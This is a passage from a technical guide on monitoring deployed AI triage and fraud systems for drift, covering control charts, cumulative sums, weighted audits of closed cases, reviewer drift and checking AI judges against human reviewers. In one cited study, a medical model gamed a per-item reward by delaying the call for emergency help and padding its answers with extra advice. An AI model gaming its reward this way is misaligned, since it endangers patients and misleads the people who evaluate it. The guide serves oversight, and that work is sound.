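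The long-run chart shows the combined effect of small changes that each seem acceptable. Suppose four upgrades in a row each lower the escalation rate by half a percentage point. Reviewers approve every upgrade, and each new chart starts from the new level. After the fourth upgrade, the system escalates 6% of cases, so 20 fewer cases a day reach a person, yet none of the new charts has raised an alarm. The long-run chart still uses the original 8% as its baseline, so it shows the full drop of two percentage points.

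The limits on this chart need a different basis, because the operator already knows that the system has changed. They should mark the largest total change that the organisation will accept without a new audit, such as one percentage point in either direction. In the example, the third upgrade would take the system past that limit. The audit might find that the missing escalations were unnecessary. The organisation can then accept the lower rate, but it should keep the original baseline on the chart. Since case mix may change a lot over several years, the operator should also run each new version on the original fixed set of cases.

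### Limits from one model applied to another

A new version may need new limits even when its average rate is similar to the old one's, because limits also depend on how much the measure varies. If a new version still escalates an average of 80 cases a day but the standard deviation rises from 8.6 to 12.9, the old three-sigma limits are only two standard deviations from the mean. They would raise a false alarm about every 22 days instead of every 370.

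Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether alarm rules developed on GPT-4o-mini would work unchanged on Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. The models worked through 100-turn dialogues in which they had to track things such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. For each model, 18 dialogues contained planned changes in difficulty and 12 did not.

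A cumulative sum of accuracy detected the change in 6 of the 18 Llama dialogues that contained one, and in 1 of 18 for Gemma. A rule based on the logical coherence of the answers signalled in 11 of the 18 for Llama and 16 of the 18 for Gemma, but it also gave false alarms in 6 of the 12 Llama dialogues without a change and in 3 of 12 for Gemma.

Şenol then tried a cumulative sum chart that took its centre and spread from the first 30 turns of each dialogue, so that only the threshold carried over from GPT-4o-mini. The chart detected 13 of 18 changes with GPT-4o-mini and 14 of 18 with Llama. It raised false alarms in 0 of 12 dialogues with GPT-4o-mini and 3 of 12 with Llama. With so few dialogues, this difference could be chance, and a threshold set on GPT-4o-mini would be expected to look best on that model. The evidence that limits fail to transfer is therefore clearer for the original rules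 than for this version.

The experiment differs from case monitoring in important ways. The models were not the strongest available, and the accuracy charts needed correct answers, which an operator usually lacks. Each chart also followed a single conversation, which gives far less data than 1,000 cases a day. In Şenol's simulations, only a fall in accuracy of about 50 percentage points could be detected reliably from a single dialogue, compared with about 10 points from 18 pooled dialogues. Limits based on large daily totals may transfer somewhat better, but nobody appears to have tested this for escalation rates. The result does agree with Roy and colleagues' finding that thresholds tuned on one simulated patient population failed on another.

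New limits should also be calculated from a period free of the fault they are meant to detect. When Şenol's models had to rely on the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within roughly 20 turns, even in dialogues that never became harder. Those dialogues were supposed to show normal behaviour, and for most versions of the accuracy chart no threshold kept false alarms to the 5% target. A new triage system could also start to deteriorate in its first days, perhaps as its memory fills up. The operator should therefore audit decisions from both the beginning and the end of the new baseline period before accepting its limits.

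## Drift that leaves the rates unchanged, and the audits that reveal it

Closure rate, escalation rate and investigation depth are only proxies for correctness, so a system can get much worse while every chart stays level. The operator can find some of these changes in the logs, but can find others only by having people re-review cases that the system has closed.

### The wrong cases reach a person

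Suppose 20 of the example system's 1,000 daily cases are serious. The system escalates 80 cases a day, including 18 of the serious ones. After the vendor replaces the underlying model, the system still escalates 80 cases a day, but only 9 of them are serious.

| Cases per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 80 | 80 |
| Serious and escalated | 18 | 9 |
| Closed | 920 | 920 |
| Serious and closed (false closures) | 2 | 11 |

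The escalation rate stays at 8%, and depth need not change either. The first sign would probably be a drop in the share of escalations that reviewers confirm as serious, which falls from 22.5% to 11.25%. On a daily chart of that share, with 80 cases per point, the lower control limit is about 8.5%, and an alarm takes about five days on average. The chart requires no extra review work because reviewers already give these verdicts.

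But the confirmed share would drop in the same way if fewer serious cases arrived. If only 10 serious cases came in each day and the system caught 9 of them, reviewers would again confirm 9 out of 80. The system would then wrongly close one case a day instead of 11. The escalated cases look identical in both situations, so someone has to read a sample of the closed ones.

### Two changes that cancel out

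Suppose the example again starts with equal numbers of card payments and bank transfers, but both escalation rates then fall by a fifth, from 4% to 3.2% and from 12% to 9.6%, while transfers grow from half to three quarters of all cases. The system now escalates 250 × 0.032 = 8 card payments and 750 × 0.096 = 72 transfers, which again makes 80. The baseline version of the system would have escalated 10 + 90 = 100 of the same cases, so 20 cases a day no longer reach a person.

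The logs are enough to reveal this. A chart adjusted for case mix compares the 80 escalations with the expected 100, which gives z = −2.1 for a single day and −5.6 for a week. With limits at ±3, a daily chart would take about six days on average to raise an alarm. A count of arrivals by type would also show that transfers had jumped from 500 to 750 a day, and an escalation rate that stays flat despite such a large change in case mix is a reason to investigate.

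Changes in different groups can cancel out because of how a system is tuned. Many teams adjust a system after each update so that the number of escalations matches what reviewers can handle, which keeps the total level however much the numbers for individual groups change.

### Harm to one group of customers

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, simulated a fraud model whose operators adjusted it in this way. The model approved or declined payments in 500 batches of 1,000, and about 4% of the payments were fraudulent. A missed fraud counted as a loss of 1 and a wrongly declined payment as a loss of 0.1, so the model declined any payment with an estimated fraud probability above 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Three in ten payments came from a customer segment that stood in for a legally protected group, and fraud was no more common in that segment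 than elsewhere.

At batch 300, a simulated retraining made the model treat membership of the segment as a sign of fraud. Aldridge and Krawciw also reset the decision threshold to keep the overall decline rate at 12.5%, which they describe as standard practice after retraining. The decline rate for legitimate customers in the segment rose from 11.2% to 25.4%, while the rate for other legitimate customers fell from 11.2% to 5.3%. The average over all legitimate customers barely moved, so a chart of all false declines would not have revealed the change.

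They monitored five measures, averaging each over the latest 20 batches, and set an alarm at three baseline standard deviations from the mean. The measure they favour divides the cost of the model's wrong decisions by its surprise, which is the gap between the predicted and actual cost of declining the payment. If the model declines a legitimate payment with an estimated fraud probability of 10%, just over the threshold, the predicted cost is 0.1 − 1.1 × 0.10 = −0.01 and the actual cost is 0.1, so the surprise is 0.11 and the ratio is 0.1/0.11 = 0.91. With an estimate of 30%, the surprise is 0.33 and the ratio is 0.30. The ratio therefore falls when the model becomes more confident in its wrong decisions, even if it makes no more of them.

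| Measure | Before | After | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall decline rate | 12.4% | 12.4% | None in 200 batches |
| Fraud loss per payment | 0.0227 | 0.0238 | None in 200 batches |
| Cost of wrong decisions per payment | 0.0334 | 0.0346 | None in 200 batches |
| Surprise per payment, wrong decisions only | 0.0435 | 0.0464 | 19 batches |
| Ratio of cost to surprise | 0.769 | 0.745 | 13 batches |

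The ratio detected the change without any information about segments, so it is useful when nobody thought to chart the affected group. However, it requires the true outcome of every payment. Aldridge and Krawciw expect outcomes to arrive within weeks, when customers dispute fraudulent charges. But a declined payment never leads to a dispute, so an operator would have to contact customers or let a random sample of doubtful payments through. A simple chart of the segment's own decline rate would have worked faster and without outcomes. The segment had about 300 payments per batch, which puts the chart's upper limit at 18%. The rate after retraining was at least 24%, so the chart would almost certainly have raised an alarm on the first batch.

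To test the thresholds, Aldridge and Krawciw ran 810 simulations with different window lengths, limits and strengths of drift. The ratio detected 79% of the changes overall. With the 20-batch window, the results depended heavily on where they set the limit:

| Limit, in standard deviations | Weak drift detected | Medium drift detected | Strong drift detected | Mean delay for medium drift, when detected |
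|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 100% | 100% | 18 batches |
| 4 | 43% | 100% | 100% | 35 batches |
| 5 | 13% | 80% | 100% | 83 batches |

Medium drift, the change described above, moved the ratio by about four standard deviations once all 20 batches in the window came from after the retraining. The ratio therefore crosses a limit of three standard deviations when about three quarters of the batches in the window come from after the retraining. Crossing a limit of four takes a full window of such batches and often some luck, and crossing a limit of five takes a lot of luck. If each missed change counts as a delay of 200 batches, the mean delay at the strictest limit rises from 83 batches to 106. At a limit of three, false alarms occurred on 0.4% of the batches that Aldridge and Krawciw had set aside to measure them.

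The data are synthetic and contain a single abrupt change, and Aldridge and Krawciw have not validated the monitor on production data. The model also scores payments rather than investigating them. But the central result, that one group's gain can hide another's loss when the total stays fixed, follows from arithmetic and would also apply to a system that closes and escalates cases.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found something similar when monitoring the quality of language model output. An inexpensive AI judge scored every response, and a stronger judge scored a sample of them. Quality fell slightly on one topic only, and the drop was partly artificial. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even when the stronger judge scored 30% of responses. A monitor with a separate chart for each topic detected it with the same number of scores from the stronger judge.

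### A baseline that was already bad

If the fraud model had penalised the segment from the first batch, the ratio would have started at 0.745 and stayed there without triggering an alarm. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that their measure also depends on the cost someone assigned to each kind of error. If a wrongful decline is assigned a tenth of the cost of a missed fraud, thousands of wrongful declines can seem unimportant. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore want an independent review of those costs before anyone calibrates the monitor.

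An organisation can address this problem by comparing the system with a standard set independently of its past behaviour. It might decide that at most 0.3% of closures may be false. In the first example, a system that made 11 false closures a day from the start would have a false-closure rate of 1.2% and fail that standard, even if its charts were stable.

The initial audit needs to be repeated because criminals change their methods. Each repeat needs to use the same written standard, because a moving baseline would hide a slow decline.

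### Steps that continue while the work gets worse

A depth chart stays level if the system runs every required search but stops using the results. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, recorded a similar gap between checklist scores and the quality of the work in an AI agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video. Reviewers scored recordings against nine groups of technical checks and rated their overall impression from 1 to 10. In a test version of the agent, the average impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 between mid-May and the end of June 2026. Eight of the nine checklist scores stayed at 92% or higher, and the ninth fell only to 87%.

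One reviewer scored almost all of these recordings, so a change of reviewers cannot explain the fall, although that person's standards may have shifted. Zhang and Esposito conclude that a technical form should always include a question about overall quality. An audit of closed cases could similarly ask whether the reviewer would have been satisfied with the investigation, regardless of which checklist items the system completed.

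The gap can also open when the operator rewards the charted measure. If a team compares several sets of instructions and keeps the one with the fewest closures below eight checks, it will favour versions that make an eighth check whether or not the check is useful. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same problem arises with an AI judge, a model that grades another system's output. A team that tries many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one is, on this argument, teaching the system to score well with the judge, even if nobody retrains the model.

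Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which a medical model earned points for each item of advice on a list. It learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to make up the points with additional advice. Judged on separate criteria from physicians, its answers were less appropriate than those of the untrained model. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend testing each changed system on cases not used in its development, with assessors who do not know which version they are grading. The operator of a system that closes cases should also keep at least one measure that is never used for tuning.

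Reviewers can check the investigation as well as the outcome. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) does this for clinical AI, grading the intermediate decisions for validity and potential harm. Operators can also rerun an archived case after adding a record to a source that the system always searches. The added record should force an escalation. If the system searches the source and still closes the case, it is not using what it finds.

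### Re-reviewing a random sample of closed cases

Radiologists would face the same problem if AI reported normal chest X-rays without a human reader, which UK rules do not currently allow. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) note that hospitals could no longer use their usual discrepancy audits, because there would be no human report to compare with the AI's. They suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal. They do not think hospitals can rely on reports of harm, because staff report few of the problems that medical devices cause.

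The number of reviews determines what such an audit can show. If a share f of closures is false, the chance that n random reviews find none is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

With n = 300, this chance is 5% when f is 1%, so a clean audit of 300 baseline closures is still consistent with a false-closure rate of up to 1%. In the first example, a system with 11 false closures a day would pass such an audit 3% of the time, one with 5 a day would pass 20% of the time, and one with 2 a day would pass 52% of the time. A clean result is therefore good evidence against 11 false closures a day but weak evidence against 5. To lower the upper bound to 0.2%, reviewers would have to check about 1,500 closures and find no false ones.

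An ongoing audit can add up its findings from day to day. With 100 reviews a day, reviewers in the first example would find an average of 0.22 false closures a day before the change and 1.2 after it. A cumulative sum adds each day's count, subtracts 0.5, and resets any negative total to zero. If the alarm is set to go off when the total reaches 3, false alarms occur about once every 15 months, and the change is detected after about five days on average. By then the system has made about 54 false closures, compared with 10 in the same time at the old rate.

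The audit takes 20 hours of work a day at 12 minutes per case, more than the 16 hours that reviewers spend on escalations. Detecting the drift takes about 490 reviews on average, mostly regardless of how many are done each day, so an operator who can audit only 20 cases a day would wait about 25 days.

Running an ordinary significance test on the latest results every time a new review comes in produces too many false alarms. Li tried this with a test at the 5% level on streams in which nothing changed, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of them. A cumulative sum or a betting chart avoids the problem because its threshold allows for repeated checking.

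The results of infrequent audits also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito estimated how fast the interview agent's quality changed for reasons that its change log did not explain. After about five weeks without an evaluation, the uncertainty about its quality was as large as the effect of the agent's biggest planned update. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of one to 21 weeks, but it favours a small daily audit over a large yearly one.

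Reviewers' mistakes matter more in this audit than in most because false closures are rare. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of correct closures as false, they add about one finding a day. The audit would then produce 1.2 findings a day before the change, as many as it would produce after the change if reviewers made no mistakes. A second reviewer should therefore confirm every finding, which takes only one or two extra reviews a day.

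The second reviewer should also see a random sample of the closures that the first one accepted. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, the annotators sent 23% of the decisions they graded to a senior reviewer, mostly because their ratings of potential harm differed widely. A random check of the remaining decisions, which had raised no concern, changed 2.0% of them from acceptable to unacceptable or vice versa. The task was different, but that error rate is higher than the false-closure rate the example audit is meant to detect.

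### Estimating how many serious cases the system misses

The audit can also give the share of serious cases that the system catches. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) sets out the calculation for programs that search electronic health records for patients with a disease. Reviewers check every patient the program flags and a random sample of m of the N patients it does not flag. Each missed patient in the sample counts as N/m patients.

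In the example, reviewers see all escalations and 100 of the 920 closures, so each false closure they find stands for 9.2. Suppose that in the week after the change they find 8 false closures and confirm 63 serious cases among the escalations. That gives an estimated 8 × 9.2 ≈ 74 false closures, so the system caught about 63/(63 + 74) ≈ 46% of serious cases. With only eight findings, the true figure could be between about 30% and 66%, but even the top of that range is well below the 90% that the system caught before.

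### Reviewing suspect cases more often

Most random reviews confirm that an ordinary closure was correct. Reviewers would find more errors if they concentrated on error-prone cases, such as those that were complex, investigated shallowly or closed after searches that returned nothing.

Suppose the 920 daily closures consist of 65 complex and 855 routine cases, and 8 of the 11 false closures are among the complex ones. If reviewers check 50 closures of each type each day, they will find an average of 6.3 false closures, about five times as many as in a random sample of 100. This 6.3% overstates the false-closure rate because the sample contains a disproportionate number of complex cases. Weighting corrects for this by counting each complex closure in the sample as 65/50 = 1.3 closures and each routine one as 855/50 = 17.1. The weighted estimate averages 11 false closures a day, which matches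 the true number.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) used the same correction in an audit of a language model system that matches patients to clinical trials. The audit drew about a quarter of its sample from each of four groups, although the largest group made up 82.1% of all pairs and the smallest 4.0%. Each group's weight is its share of all pairs divided by its share of the audit. If a clinician agreed with the reference on 95% of pairs in the largest group and 50% in each of the other three, the raw agreement would be 61% and the weighted agreement 87%.

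Weighting corrects the average, but it can make a single finding very influential. In the example, one false closure among the 50 routine cases adds 17 to that day's estimate. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), an audit of a model that searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, bases its whole estimate of missed cases on one report. Reviewers read 28 of the reports in which the model had found no pregnancy, and one did mention a pregnancy. The raw error rate is 3.6%, but the weighted rate is 0.3%, because the missed report represented only 4.9 reports while the other 27 represented almost 1,500.

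The choice of suspect cases also depends on past experience. If fraudsters find a method that looks routine, so that all 11 false closures fall among the routine cases, the targeted audit finds an average of 0.64 of them a day, while a random sample of the same size would find 1.2. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want a random sample alongside any high-risk sample, with separate results for each.

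In *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025) tested a method that automatically splits the review budget between points similar to those with large past errors and regions that nobody has checked for a long time. They simulated models that predict a number, and changed the true relation between inputs and output in 1% of the input space. With 20 checks per step and the same false-alarm rate, their method detected the change 39% sooner on average than random sampling. Giving 20% to 50% of the budget to neglected regions generally worked better than giving them 80%.

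Detection was still slow for small changes, taking more than 100 steps, or over 2,000 checks, when the shift was only as large as the ordinary noise. The simulation also allowed checks at any point, whereas an operator can review only the cases that arrive. Most operators could reasonably devote at least half of the audit to a random sample and the rest to suspect cases, and review the split every few months.

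### When the reviewers drift

Comparing audits over time requires reviewers to apply the same standard throughout. If reviewers come to trust the system, they may confirm its decisions more readily, which will make it appear to improve.

Luis and colleagues looked for this effect in a study of chest X-ray software. Four readers at each of two hospital groups accepted or rejected the AI's findings on 180 images, spread over ten sessions in three months. At the first site, agreement started at about 72% and showed no trend. At the second, the log-odds of agreement rose by 0.074 per session (p = 0.020), equivalent to a rise from about 70% to just over 80%. The readers at the second site were less senior and did the work alongside their clinical duties, while the experienced radiographers at the first had dedicated time for it.

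The evidence for a change is weaker than the p-value suggests. The statistical model allowed each reader a different starting level but assumed the same trend for all four. In fact, one reader's agreement rose, another's fell, and two showed no clear trend. Luis and colleagues also plotted a cumulative sum chart for each reader, and none of the charts crossed the control limits. Since the study did not have the true diagnoses, a rise in agreement could mean that readers had stopped thinking for themselves or that they had correctly learned when to trust the software.

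Planted cases can distinguish between these explanations. The operator can regularly give reviewers closed cases that experts have already agreed were decided wrongly, without identifying them, and chart the share that reviewers catch. A falling share would indicate that the reviewers had become less critical.

Reviewers may also lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays will gradually change what they call abnormal, and suggest giving them a random selection of normal ones. The audit of closed cases can serve the same purpose if the operator mixes the 100 sampled closures with the day's 80 escalations. If the operator also hides the system's decisions, reviewers cannot simply agree with them. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of mammograms in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy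 of experienced radiologists.

A change of reviewers can look like drift even if each reviewer is consistent. Zhang and Esposito analysed 2,611 real interviews by their agent, scored in 14 batches. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The stricter one joined in May and took about half of each batch from then on. Between 9 May and 10 August, the agent's adjusted score improved by 0.48 standard deviations, but the change of reviewers lowered the average by 0.34, so the raw figures showed only a small improvement. Over the whole period from March to August, the raw trend was almost exactly flat.

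The stricter reviewer gave much lower marks than his colleague for delays in conversation but flagged critical failures less often, so applying the same correction to all his scores would not have worked. Zhang and Esposito compared the two reviewers within each batch, where the agent was the same for both, and estimated a separate correction for each part of the form. This works only if some reviewers overlap, so they recommend that at least one person score part of every batch and that two people score a fraction of the cases.

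In an audit of closures, the effect could be just as large. If one reviewer marks 0.2% of closures as false and a stricter colleague marks 1.2%, giving the colleague half of the work raises the measured rate to 0.7% without any change in the system. Having both reviewers judge some of the same closures would reveal this difference, but not a shift in standards that all reviewers share. The planted cases can reveal a shared shift, because their agreed verdicts do not change.

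### Charting an AI judge against people

An AI judge could read all 920 closures a day, but the evidence that Abou Mrad and colleagues collected suggests caution about replacing human auditors with one. In an evaluation of advice on children's health, judges that had to give a pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe. In another study, eight judge designs did little better than chance at distinguishing a complete clinical note from one with a fact removed. A judge with that weakness might well miss a false closure where the system never made the decisive search.

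Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that clinicians review a random sample of the cases the judge has assessed, without seeing its verdicts, and that the operator use a risk-adjusted cumulative sum to chart how often the clinicians and the judge disagree. The sample should include cases that the judge did not flag and cases where the judge and a clinician agreed, since the judge and the clinician can make the same mistake. They made this proposal in an opinion article and have not tested it.

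The two kinds of disagreement need separate charts. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an invented example in which a judge disagrees with clinicians on 10 of 100 notes, missing five unsafe ones and wrongly flagging five safe ones. Overall agreement is 90% however many notes are unsafe. If 50 are unsafe, the judge has caught 90% of them, but if only five are, it has caught none. False closures are rare, so the second case is the usual one for a judge of closures.

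Rising disagreement can come from the system, the judge or the cases. Li's method separates the first two causes with a fixed set of human-labelled examples. At regular intervals, the current judge re-scores one of these examples, and a betting chart tracks the gap between the new score and the human label. Changes in the monitored system cannot affect these examples, so an alarm on this chart indicates that the judge has changed. If this chart and the main chart raise alarms close together, the method attributes both to the judge, because a changed judge can also distort the main chart.

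The method attributed the drift to the judge in all 60 runs in which the vendor's model behind the judge changed version. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, which also distorted the main chart, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. However, if the system and the judge change together, the method attributes everything to the judge. A single update could cause this if one vendor supplies the model for both, so the operator should use a judge from a different vendor.

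Fixed examples also don't cover new kinds of case, as Abou Mrad and colleagues note, so people still have to review fresh cases. The AI judge is most useful for choosing which closures people read. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* used an AI judge's labels to divide decisions into groups, had people grade a sample from each, and weighted the results. With this method, a poor judge makes the audit less efficient but does not bias the estimate, as long as every closure has some chance of being selected.
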